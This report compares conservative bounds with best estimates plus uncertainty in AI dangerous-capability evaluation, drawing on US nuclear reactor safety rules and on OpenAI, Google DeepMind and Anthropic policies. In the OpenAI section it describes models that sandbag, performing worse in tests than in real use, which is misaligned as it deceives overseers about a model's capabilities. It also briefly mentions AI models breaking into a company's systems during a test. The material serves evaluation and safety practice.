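# Conservative bounds and best estimates with uncertainty in AI capability evaluation

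## What a capability evaluation decides and two ways to handle its uncertainty

A capability evaluation is a set of tests that measures what an AI model can do. Developers of the most advanced models, called frontier models, run some of these tests to look for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four areas where the company thinks such harm is most likely: information that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. The results help the developer decide whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be.

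The results are always partial, because testers have a fixed set of tasks, little time, and only the prompts and tools they thought of. A typical in-depth assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the large developers belong to. Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do through prompting, tools, supporting software ("scaffolding") or extra training. Someone with more patience or a better method may elicit more than the testers did. The difference between what the test measured and what a capable user could obtain is called the elicitation gap.

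Someone has to decide what to assume about ability the tests did not bring out. Conservative bounding means choosing pessimistic assumptions, so that the true value should be no worse than the result. The alternative is to estimate the most realistic value the evidence supports and state how uncertain it is. US nuclear regulators have allowed this second approach in reactor safety analysis since the late 1980s.

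### From a threat scenario to a decision

A model's skill can be impressive without being dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's money, expertise and equipment to a ladder that already reaches part of the way up, to which AI adds rungs. The same rungs may bring a trained virologist to the gate but leave a novice far below it, so an evaluation score means little until someone specifies which actor the AI is helping and towards which harmful outcome.

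Evaluators therefore begin with a threat scenario, in which a particular kind of actor attempts a particular kind of harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study that illustrates the whole process. The actor in its scenario was a person with a little relevant training. For biology, this meant at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, and at most an unfinished undergraduate degree. The harm was an attack capable of causing 100 or more casualties.

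Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build such a weapon, so the participants wrote plans. Some used an ordinary search engine, some used the model, and one group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Subject experts who did not know which group had written each plan graded every stage, from acquiring materials to deployment. They scored accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the chance that the stage would succeed. The researchers had defined "material uplift" in advance as a statistically significant and meaningfully large improvement over what people could manage with public tools.

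The outcome depended heavily on the criterion. Plans written with the model sometimes received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon used the findings when deciding on mitigations and deployment.

Written plans are a proxy task, a safe substitute for what evaluators care about. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on proxies does not always predict performance in real situations, and proposes that researchers check the link statistically before they extend a finding to tasks unlike the ones they tested. Its example of a strong link is an R² above 0.25, which means the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in the outcomes it should predict but could leave nearly three quarters unexplained.

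Most models never go through a study of this size. It takes less work to compare a new model with an older one that has already been fully assessed. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This kind of comparison is quick, and it is as reliable as the earlier conclusion about the stronger model.

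Both approaches end in a comparison with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a policy or rule requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) defines it more loosely, as the point at which a model's capabilities may require further assessment, stronger safeguards, or both. Developers write these thresholds in words, such as "able to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon", so setting a matching cut-off score, such as 60% on a test, takes judgement even before anyone runs the model. The Frontier Model Forum counts this translation from words to scores among the hardest parts of the work.

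### A score of 40% and a threshold of 60%

Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, and the developer has set 60% as its threshold for stronger safeguards. Two analysts looking at this result both know that attackers may prompt the model better than the testers did, that they may fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their choosing), and that techniques will improve before the next evaluation.

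| | Bounding analyst | Best-estimate analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 40 | 40 |
| Better prompting and tools | +15 | +6 |
| Fine-tuning by attackers | +10 | +3 |
| Progress before the next test | +5 | +1 |
| Assessed capability | 70 | 50 |

For each line, the bounding analyst has picked a figure that she would be surprised to see exceeded. Her total is above 60%, so she recommends the stronger safeguards. Her own best estimate might well be 50%, and she does not predict that attackers will reach 70%.

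The best-estimate analyst has used the figures he thinks most realistic, but his estimate of 50 could be wrong, so he must also report his uncertainty. Suppose past errors lead him to describe it as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. He can then be 95% confident that the true value is below about 58. That is under the threshold of 60, so he recommends no change. In this procedure, called best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU), the analyst makes a realistic calculation and adds its quantified uncertainty before comparing the result with the limit.

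Their disagreement could easily disappear, though. If the standard deviation were 8 points, the upper figure would be about 63 and the best-estimate analyst would agree with the bounding analyst. His conclusion depends on a spread that he must be able to defend, and hers depends on allowances that are large enough, but neither analyst gets these numbers from the test itself.

### Best estimates, bounds and worst cases

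Much of this vocabulary comes from older safety fields, where practitioners have learned how it can mislead. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British nuclear industry guide from the Safety Directors Forum, gives the example of a worker's radiation dose in an accident. The best estimate might be 15 millisieverts (the unit of dose) and the conservative estimate 60.

"Best estimate" can refer to the mean (the arithmetic average), the median (the value with half the cases on either side) or the mode (the most common value). These are equal for a symmetrical bell curve but can be far apart for a lopsided distribution. Capability gains may well be lopsided. If most attackers gain nothing from fine-tuning and a few gain 30 points, the median and mode are both zero, while the mean is above zero. The guide favors the mean for such cases because it rises as the long tail grows.

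A bound is a value that the truth should not exceed, while calling a value the worst case makes the stronger claim that nothing credible lies beyond it. The same guide describes 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste with a mean activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels. Of these, 90% fall below 2.0 and 99% below 3.4, but the highest so far reached 29. An analyst could call 2.0, 3.4 or 29 conservative, and a later consignment could still exceed 29. Similarly, an AI evaluator could assume a skilled criminal group or a state laboratory with an unlimited budget, and readers can't tell which one if the evaluator says only "we were conservative".

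The safety margin is the distance an analyst keeps between the assessed value and the limit to cover error and change. In the invented case, the raw score is 20 points below the threshold, and the argument is about whether that is enough. The elicitation margin is the part of the safety margin that covers the elicitation gap.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats a dangerous-capability test as estimating the *lower* bound of what systems can do, because success shows that an ability is there, while failure may only mean that the testers did not find it. A conservative bound for safety purposes has to be an upper one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, calls most AI risk evaluations "conservatively biased" towards underestimating worst-case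 risks. This report uses "conservative" in the opposite sense, following nuclear usage, to describe a figure that overstates the danger.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Safety analysts also separate uncertainty by its source. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of events, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge. For example, the number of times a particular relief valve will work before it fails is an aleatory uncertainty, while the true failure rate of such valves is an epistemic uncertainty that more data would reduce.

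The difference affects how to interpret a score of 40%. If the model succeeds at random in four out of ten attempts at the same task, an attacker who can try five times and can tell when an attempt has worked will succeed about 92% of the time. If the model instead always solves four of the ten tasks and never solves the other six, retrying doesn't help the attacker, but the testers still don't know whether a better prompt would let the model solve some of the six.

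The distinction is not always this clear. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss stops being random to someone who knows the full physical state of the coin, so whether uncertainty counts as random depends on the chosen model of analysis. In evaluations, the uncertainty that is hard to handle is mostly epistemic, and mostly what Drouin and colleagues call completeness uncertainty, which comes from things the analysis leaves out. For known omissions, the guidance lets analysts extend the analysis or use a bounding calculation to show that the omission is insignificant. For omissions that nobody has thought of, it relies on other protections such as safety margins. A prompting technique that has not been invented yet belongs to the second group.

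### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluation can miss a dangerous capability or lead a developer to restrict a harmless model, and these errors harm different people. If the developer misses a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, the victims are mostly people who had no say in the release and no share in the revenue. Restricting a harmless model loses the developer sales and deprives its customers of a useful tool.

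Some of those customers may be defenders. Musheno reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days after OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July 2026. Unnecessary limits on a cyber-capable model can slow such work. Similarly, according to the nuclear guide, an overcautious analysis of a reactor or waste store may require extra inspections that expose maintenance workers to real radiation to guard against an exaggerated accident.

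The Frontier Model Forum says developers may err towards sending too many models for further assessment, since missing a capability has more serious consequences than additional testing. That is hard to dispute, but extra testing is the least burdensome form of caution. The comparison is harder when caution means delaying or withholding a product.

In the invented case, with a best estimate of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, there is about a 2.3% chance that the model is really above 60. If the only aim is to minimize expected harm, restricting the model makes sense once a miss is more than about 43 times as harmful as a false alarm. Many people would put the ratio far higher for a mass-casualty weapon, and on that view the best-estimate analyst should also recommend safeguards, while keeping his estimate at 50. Larger allowances reduce misses but increase false alarms, whereas better measurement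 can reduce both.

### Capability, harm and acceptable risk

That last calculation combined three questions that people in this debate often fail to separate: what the model can realistically do, how likely harm is as a result, and how much risk is tolerable.

Answering the first question does not settle the second. The Forum notes that estimating the probability of harm from a capability requires further quantities, such as how many people might attempt the attack, how likely they are to pursue it, and how often they would succeed under real conditions. The third question is a choice about values, which measurement cannot settle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the established standards in separating risk analysis, which works out consequences and likelihoods, from risk evaluation, which judges whether the result is acceptable.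 Google DeepMind (2025) also lists analyzing capabilities and determining whether risk is acceptable as distinct parts of its process, and some developers assign them to different people.

Capability thresholds blur the distinction. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider limits stated directly as an amount of risk more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. So they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. A capability threshold set this way already includes judgments about harm and how much of it to accept.

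It therefore matters whether caution goes into the threshold or the capability estimate. If a developer sets its threshold at 60% because it believes real danger begins at 75%, and an analyst then raises the model's score by 30 points to be cautious, the evaluation includes two layers of caution, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should. Someone who wants realistic capability estimates can still be very averse to risk, and can ask for a low threshold or for 99% confidence instead of 95%. The dispute between bounds and best estimates is mainly about what to record as the model's capability when the tests have shown only part of it.

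## How nuclear safety analysis moved from conservative rules to best estimates

In most power reactors, water carries heat away from the fuel. If a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the plant's ordinary supply can replace it, this is called a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, initially at around 6% of the reactor's full power, so emergency pumps and pressurized tanks must quickly get new water into the core. Nobody can test this by breaking the largest pipe in a working power station, so regulators have to rely on calculations. In the United States, they have spent fifty years deciding how pessimistic those calculations should be.

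### The limit on cladding temperature

The fuel consists of ceramic pellets stacked inside long zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, which gives off more heat, produces hydrogen and leaves the tubes brittle. US rules therefore limit the peak cladding temperature, the temperature at the hottest point on any tube, to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).

The limit is in section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46). eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* also limits oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness, and hydrogen to 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. Operators must show that their emergency cooling meets these limits for pipe breaks of many sizes and positions, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water pouring from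 both ends.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated US reactors, set these limits in 1973. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains the reasoning in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule it proposed in July 2026. The limits were meant to keep the tubes intact enough to hold the pellets in separate rods, with room for water to flow between them. The 2,200 °F limit has not changed, but operators can now choose how to calculate the temperature they compare with it.

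### Appendix K and the experiments that followed

The rule took effect in 1974 with detailed instructions for the calculation, called Appendix K. Among other things, analysts had to assume that:

- the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power;
- radioactive decay produced 20% more heat than the industry's 1971 standard predicted;
- once part of a tube had dried out in the first phase of the accident, efficient boiling could not resume there during that phase, even if water came back;
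- in some large breaks, emergency water that arrived while steam was still rushing out of the vessel never reached the core.

Analysts also had to assume the failure of whichever single piece of safety equipment would make the accident worst.

Each assumption had a reason. For example, a power meter might read 2% low. Choosing pessimistic values also takes less knowledge than choosing accurate ones, which helped in the early 1970s, when researchers had little data. An analyst doesn't need to know the true decay heat to be fairly sure that 120% of the standard is enough.

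The drawback of an Appendix K calculation was that it gave the temperature only for an accident in which every pessimistic assumption held at once. An operator who calculated 2,100 °F could not tell whether the cladding would really reach 2,000 °F or 1,300 °F. *Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US*, an article from Brookhaven National Laboratory and the NRC, describes the consequences as conservative safety margins together with economic and operational penalties.

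Researchers then spent years measuring what Appendix K had assumed. At the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho, they built a small working reactor and drained its coolant through a simulated pipe break. In early large-break tests, water swept back through the core within seconds and cooled the cladding. Appendix K did not let analysts count on this cooling, though some specialists suspected that the temperature sensors attached to the cladding had contributed to it. Many other experiments in the late 1970s and early 1980s also contributed data, and engineers used them to build realistic computer models. Comparing those models with Appendix K calculations showed how conservative the older method was.

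### The 1988 change

The NRC moved toward best estimates in stages. In 1983 its staff told the commissioners of a plan to let companies voluntarily use statistical uncertainty analysis. According to the NRC's later summary, companies could use the analysis to justify relaxing the pessimistic assumptions they had added themselves, but they had to keep the ones that Appendix K required.

The amendment of September 1988 went further by letting an operator use a model that, in the eCFR text, "realistically describes the behavior of the reactor system". The operator must compare the model with relevant experiments, identify the uncertainties in the method and its inputs, and estimate the uncertainty of the result. The operator must then account for that uncertainty, so that there is "a high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. The rule does not set a number for this probability,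 but NRC guidance accepted 95%.

This is best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU), the procedure that the best-estimate analyst followed in the hacking example. The NRC allowed operators to submit a best estimate only if they also quantified its uncertainty. If a model predicts 1,600 °F and the analyst cannot say how wrong it might be, the calculation fails the rule even if the prediction is accurate.

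The NRC also kept Appendix K. The next paragraph of the rule still lets an operator use a model with Appendix K's required features, so no plant had to take on the extra work of changing methods in 1988. The NRC concluded that a realistic calculation with defensible uncertainty could be good enough, but it did not conclude that conservative calculations were wrong.

### How the CSAU method works

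Operators now needed a way to quantify their uncertainty. The NRC offered one acceptable approach, the code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU) method. "Code" here means the computer program that simulates the accident. CSAU has 14 steps in three stages.

In the first stage, analysts check whether the code suits the problem. They specify the accident (step 1) and the plant (step 2), because a code that works for a large break may work badly for a small one. Experts then list the physical processes involved and rank them by how strongly they affect the result (step 3). The analysts choose one version of the code and freeze it (step 4), so that nobody can adjust it later to match a particular experiment. They collect its documentation (step 5) and compare what the code can simulate with the experts' list (step 6). If the code leaves out a highly ranked process, they must fix this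 or use another code.

In the second stage, the analysts measure how wrong the code tends to be. They select experiments that cover the important processes (step 7) and decide how finely to divide the plant into volumes for the code's calculations (step 8). They run the code on the experiments and record the errors (step 9). Then they ask whether those errors would be different in a real plant (step 10, the "scaling" in the method's name), because test rigs are much smaller than reactors, and water and steam can behave differently in a larger vessel.

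In the third stage, analysts work out how uncertain the plant's condition is, including its power level and the age of its fuel (step 11), and run the code with different values to see how much each one affects the result (step 12). They combine these effects with the errors from the second stage (step 13) and state the total uncertainty, so they can compare an upper value with the 2,200 °F limit (step 14).

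Much of the work comes before any statistics. The experts' ranking in step 3 is especially important, because a process they overlook or rank too low can be left out of every later step. The NRC later refined CSAU into a broader procedure called the Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Process, which still depends on analysts knowing which processes matter.

### Four ways to combine realism and caution

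An accident calculation involves several choices, and an analyst can be realistic about one and pessimistic about another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that publishes nuclear safety standards, describes four combinations in its guidance on accident analysis.

| | Computer code | Plant conditions entered into the code | Which safety equipment works |
|---|---|---|---|
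| Option 1 | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative assumption |
| Option 2 | Realistic | Conservative | Conservative assumption |
| Option 3 | Realistic | Realistic, with uncertainty | Conservative assumption |
| Option 4 | Realistic | Realistic, with uncertainty | Based on probabilities |

An Appendix K calculation is an example of Option 1. Engineers usually use "BEPU" to mean Option 3, which still includes a good deal of bounding. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, by Mendizábal Sanz (2024), an engineer at Spain's nuclear regulator, describes the procedure for a loss-of-coolant accident. Analysts first set the ordinary uncertain inputs to typical values and search for the break size, break position and equipment failure that produce the highest temperature. They fix those three, then vary the ordinary inputs at random.

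The procedure is practical, but the break that is worst under typical conditions may not be worst under unusual ones. Some researchers have proposed an "extended BEPU" that also assigns probabilities to equipment failures, an approach close to Option 4.

Mendizábal Sanz also explains why analysts often set operating conditions at the edge of what the license allows. They have to show that every permitted way of running the plant is safe, and a plant that usually runs at a lower temperature may still be allowed to run at a higher one. A similar question arises for AI models, whose typical use may be much milder than the use a release makes possible.

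### Why 59 runs are enough

A simulation of a reactor accident can take a long time, so analysts want as few runs as possible. In early CSAU work, they ran the code a limited number of times, fitted a simple formula to the results and sampled that formula thousands of times instead. This became laborious as the number of uncertain inputs grew. A 1941 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks gave them a simpler method.

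The goal is an upper *tolerance limit*, which involves two percentages. The first is coverage, the share of possible outcomes that lie below the limit. The second is confidence, the probability that the sampling procedure produces a limit with at least that coverage. For a calculated temperature Y and a limit U that depends on the random sample, the 95/95 standard is:

P[ P(Y ≤ U) ≥ 0.95 ] ≥ 0.95

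The inner probability is the coverage and the outer one is the confidence.

Suppose the analysts pick each run's inputs at random, and let T be the true 95th percentile of the calculated temperature. Nobody knows T, but each run has a 95% chance of falling below it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fall below T is 0.95ⁿ, and the chance that at least one reaches T or higher is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Whenever that happens, the hottest run is at or above T, so at least 95% of outcomes lie at or below the hottest run. The analysts therefore need:

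1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

This means 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4. The confidence is 94.9% with 58 runs and 95.2% with 59, so the analysts run the code 59 times, take the highest temperature and compare it with 2,200 °F.

The method became so popular for two reasons. The number of uncertain inputs does not appear in the derivation, so fifty-nine runs are enough whether the analysts vary five inputs or fifty. The analysts also do not have to assume that the results follow a bell curve.

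The highest of 59 runs is not a worst case, because up to 5% of outcomes may be hotter even when the procedure works. In about one analysis in 20, more than 5% will be hotter. Usually, though, the limit is higher than the 95/95 standard requires. The highest of 59 random runs covers 98.3% of outcomes on average and has about a 45% chance of lying above the 99th percentile. Analysts who can do more runs can avoid some of this excess by using the second-highest of 93 or the third-highest of 124, which also meet the standard. A joint statement about several results also requires more runs. The usual extension of the method needs 124 to cover temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together.

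The guarantee depends on three conditions. First, analysts need to know the probability distributions of the inputs, including how the inputs depend on one another. If they give the fuel's starting temperature too narrow a range, the results of the 59 runs will also span too narrow a range.

Second, the sampling has to be random, and the analysts have to accept the result. If they dislike the first 59 runs and draw another 59, the chance that at least one set gives too low a limit rises from about 5% to about 9.5%. A list of inputs that someone thought up is also not a random sample. This matters for AI evaluations because testers usually write their own prompts.

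Third, the code has to be valid. Mendizábal Sanz writes the real outcome as:

Y_true = M(X, C) + D(X)

Here M is the computer model, X its inputs, C its adjustable settings and D the difference between the model and reality. Randomly sampling X and C shows how the model's answer varies but gives no information about D, which analysts have to estimate from experiments. If they leave something important out of the model, the statistics won't show it, whether they run the model 59 times or 59,000.

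### What operators gained

An invented example shows why operators wanted the new method. Suppose the Appendix K calculation for a large break gives 2,150 °F. Realistic runs of the same break typically give 1,500 °F, and the highest of 59 runs gives 1,850 °F.

| | Appendix K | BEPU |
|---|---|---|
| Typical result | Not calculated | 1,500 °F |
| Value compared with the limit | 2,150 °F | 1,850 °F |
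| Distance from 2,200 °F | 50 °F | 350 °F |

The reactor is the same in both columns, but the owner now has another 300 °F of calculated margin and can use some of it. According to the NRC, a plant that is no longer limited by the analysis of the largest break may be able, for example, to run at higher power, use its fuel for longer, use slower valves and allow emergency diesel generators more time to start.

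These changes can make a plant safer or less safe. According to the NRC, an owner may be able to adjust equipment to deal better with small breaks, which are rare but much more likely than large ones. Raising the plant's power, however, could increase the overall risk of a radioactive release. The effect of a realistic analysis therefore depends on whether the owner uses the margin to prepare for likelier accidents or uses all of it to increase output.

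Suppose the owner in the example raises power until the highest of the 59 runs reaches 2,120 °F. The plant still meets the rule, but an error of 100 °F in the model would now put it over the limit.

### The fuel conductivity error

Something similar happened to real plants. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages in a reactor, an effect engineers call thermal conductivity degradation. It grows with burnup, the amount of energy the fuel has already produced. Heat escapes less easily from the pellets, so at the same power they are hotter when an accident begins, and the cladding can become hotter too.

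The NRC alerted the industry to the problem in 2009. In December 2011 Westinghouse, a large reactor supplier, told the agency that the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature by more than 100 °F in a worst-case accident at one of its plants. The agency considers an error of 50 °F significant. On December 13 it issued Information Notice 2011-21, whose title, as listed in NRC's *Information Notices* (2011), refers to "realistic" models of emergency cooling. In the notice, it warned that correcting the error could raise the calculated peak temperatures for a number of plants above 2,200 °F.

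In February 2012 the NRC asked 11 plants for new analyses. These were Westinghouse customers that had already reported peak temperatures above 2,000 °F, so a correction of 100 °F or more could put them near or over the limit. Another 23 plants that used the company's models received copies of the request. NRC staff said they would recommend operating restrictions if the responses did not show that the plants met the rules.

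The correction applied to calculated temperatures for a worst-case break that none of the plants had experienced, and it does not mean that their fuel would have failed in an accident. But the error exposed the weak point of BEPU. The uncertainty analysis was supposed to cover what the engineers did not know, but it could not cover a physical effect that the fuel model left out. In the notation above, the error was in D, and varying the other inputs would not have revealed it.

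An earlier problem suggests that Appendix K sometimes does better than a best estimate at covering effects that analysts have not foreseen. In the early 1980s, experiments showed that used fuel can crumble during an accident and settle where the tube has swollen, which concentrates heat there. Appendix K did not mention this because nobody had understood it in 1974. When the NRC examined the question, it found that the known conservatism in Appendix K, which came from assumptions made for other reasons, would more than offset the extra heat.

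The agency did not extend this reassurance to the newer models, and expected engineers developing realistic methods to include the crumbling explicitly. This is probably the best practical argument for bounding in the nuclear record, because spare conservatism can cover an unexpected effect, while a realistic model has to be corrected for each one. NRC's *ECCS Performance Safety Assessment and Audit Report* (2011) describes a later assessment with similar reasoning. After research raised doubts about the limits on brittle cladding, the staff concluded that operating reactors still had enough margin, citing "current analytical conservatisms", measured cladding behavior and realistic power histories.

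Conservative rules do not protect against every surprise. The effect of the crumbling fuel happened to be smaller than the existing allowances, but nobody had chosen those allowances with it in mind. A more serious surprise came in 2006, when a test of very heavily used fuel at the Halden reactor in Norway released a large amount of fuel through a split in the cladding. More than 40% of the fuel in that specimen was close to powder. The 1974 limits assumed that fuel would stay inside the cladding, so overestimating the cladding's temperature does not directly address what happens when fuel gets out.

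### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

As of July 17, 2026, the eCFR text of section 50.46 still contained the 2,200 °F limit and both ways of calculating the temperature. Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC in 2022 to remove the section's temperature and oxidation limits, but the agency refused in July 2025, according to PRIA's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025). In March 2026 the NRC finalized Part 53, which Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) describes as a new framework for advanced reactors.

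The July 2026 proposal would add another option, in a new section 50.46a, that divides pipe breaks by size. The present requirements would remain for smaller breaks. For the largest breaks, operators could use a best estimate based on normal operating conditions, without adding an allowance for uncertainty. They would not have to assume a loss of outside power or an additional equipment failure, and they could count on equipment that does not meet the strictest safety standards. They would still have to show that the plant could cope with the break.

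The NRC justifies this on the grounds that such breaks are very unlikely. It asked experts to estimate how often pipes of different sizes would fail, and looked for the break size expected about once in 100,000 years of reactor operation. For pressurized-water reactors, the upper (95th percentile) estimates of that size were 6 to 10 inches across. The agency then raised the dividing line to the size of the largest pipe connected to the main cooling loop, partly to allow for uncertainty in the experts' estimates and for causes of failure they had not considered. Breaks in the main loop's pipes, which are about 30 inches across, would fall under the relaxed rules.

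The caution has therefore moved from calculating temperatures to choosing which accidents need a cautious calculation. That is reasonable if the estimates of how often pipes break are good. The agency checked these estimates against newer computer analyses and operating experience since 2005, and concluded that they still overstated the frequency of large breaks.

The proposal also raises a concern related to the Halden result. The NRC expects that treating the largest breaks more realistically will greatly reduce or eliminate the calculated escape of fuel, and it would let operators rely on that reduction until better data or analyses are available. The lower figure would come from assuming a milder accident, while researchers still have much to learn about how escaped fuel behaves in the coolant.

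The proposal would also let operators change some calculation methods without asking the agency first. They would need an acceptable program for checking their models and quantifying uncertainty, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The agency would then spend more of its effort reviewing that program and less reviewing individual models.

The public had until August 31 to comment. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that he hoped the commissioners would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

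## How developers' policies and EU rules treat uncertain capability results today

AI developers have no single rule or limit for dangerous capabilities, unlike American reactor owners, who all work to one federal rule and one temperature limit. Each company writes its own policy, picks its own thresholds and decides what to do with an ambiguous test result. In the European Union, a code of practice adds some common requirements. The policies in force at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in December 2026 all combine conservative bounds with best estimates, though in different places.

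### OpenAI and the attacker's result

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company had published no replacement by early December.

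OpenAI's testers try to approximate everything that the adversary in the threat scenario could get out of the model, aiming for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". They test a version that almost never refuses, using its most powerful settings and the best supporting software available. They also match the tests to the access an attacker would have. For example, they fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

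That phrase is partly a bound ("high end") and partly a realistic estimate ("expected"). It resembles the usual procedure in nuclear safety analysis, in which analysts assume the worst pipe break and then calculate its effects realistically. OpenAI assumes a capable attacker and then tries to estimate what that attacker would actually achieve.

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because prompting and tools keep improving. A lower bound cannot show that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments and reassesses when techniques change, but it does not give a standard allowance for the uncertainty or a confidence level.

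The decision passes through the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that advises senior management. For automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. If a model stays below them, the group can conclude that it has not reached the capability threshold and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. How cautious the process is therefore depends largely on where OpenAI sets the indicative thresholds. If real danger starts at a score of 60%, an indicative threshold of 45% leaves a margin of 15 percentage points for ability the test missed, while a threshold of 60% leaves none.

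OpenAI wants its evaluations to have both high recall, meaning they catch most models that have reached a threshold, and high precision, meaning most of the models they flag have reached it. Lowering an indicative score generally raises recall but reduces precision, which is a reason not to set every score very low.

OpenAI mentions an upper bound for one special case, when a model may "sandbag", or perform worse in a test than it would in real conditions. The company might then look for an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. This makes sense, because averaging a sandbagging model's scores would underestimate its ability, however precise the average. But OpenAI does not explain how to calculate the bound, which looks hard when the only available scores may be too low.

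### Google DeepMind's early warnings

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. As a precaution, the company runs early-warning evaluations with a lower "alert threshold", meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

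Suppose the critical level corresponds to 60% on a test and the alert threshold is 45%. A score is below 45% exactly when adding 15 points to it gives a total below 60%. Subtracting an allowance from the limit to set an alert threshold is therefore arithmetically equivalent to adding the same allowance to the result to get a conservative upper bound.

The bounding analyst in the hacking example recommended stronger safeguards once her total passed 60, whereas an alert at Google mainly leads to a closer look and preparation. Google can still decide afterwards that the model is below the critical level, and it bases that decision on something closer to a best judgment than the pessimistic threshold that triggered the alert. In 2025, for instance, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for a cyber level without reaching the level itself, and it sped up its work on mitigations.

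This takes less work than treating every alert as a finding, but it protects people only if the alert comes early enough and the follow-up investigation is good. A 15-point gap is too small if a new technique adds 25 points. The investigators may also miss an ability, just as the first test can.

Google DeepMind says it applies some mitigations before models reach specific critical levels. In April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but criticized the framework for still relying on internal judgment.

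### Anthropic's move from ruling out to Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used to set the most demanding standard, requiring evaluators to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. They needed strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, and they had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from a version without safety training. They then made an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next full assessment, which was due after a set increase in compute or six months of better elicitation. If they could not make the case, Anthropic would treat the model as having passed the threshold.

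This is an inability argument, a case that a model is acceptable because it cannot do the dangerous task. The policy put the burden of proof on those claiming a model was safe, so doubt counted against the model. The argument worked while models were plainly weak. In May 2025, however, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could no longer rule out, as clearly as it had for earlier models, that the model had passed the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. The company had not determined that the model had passed it.

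When it published version 3 of the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had been less clear than it expected. In biology, its models were passing most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also had an ambiguous result, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

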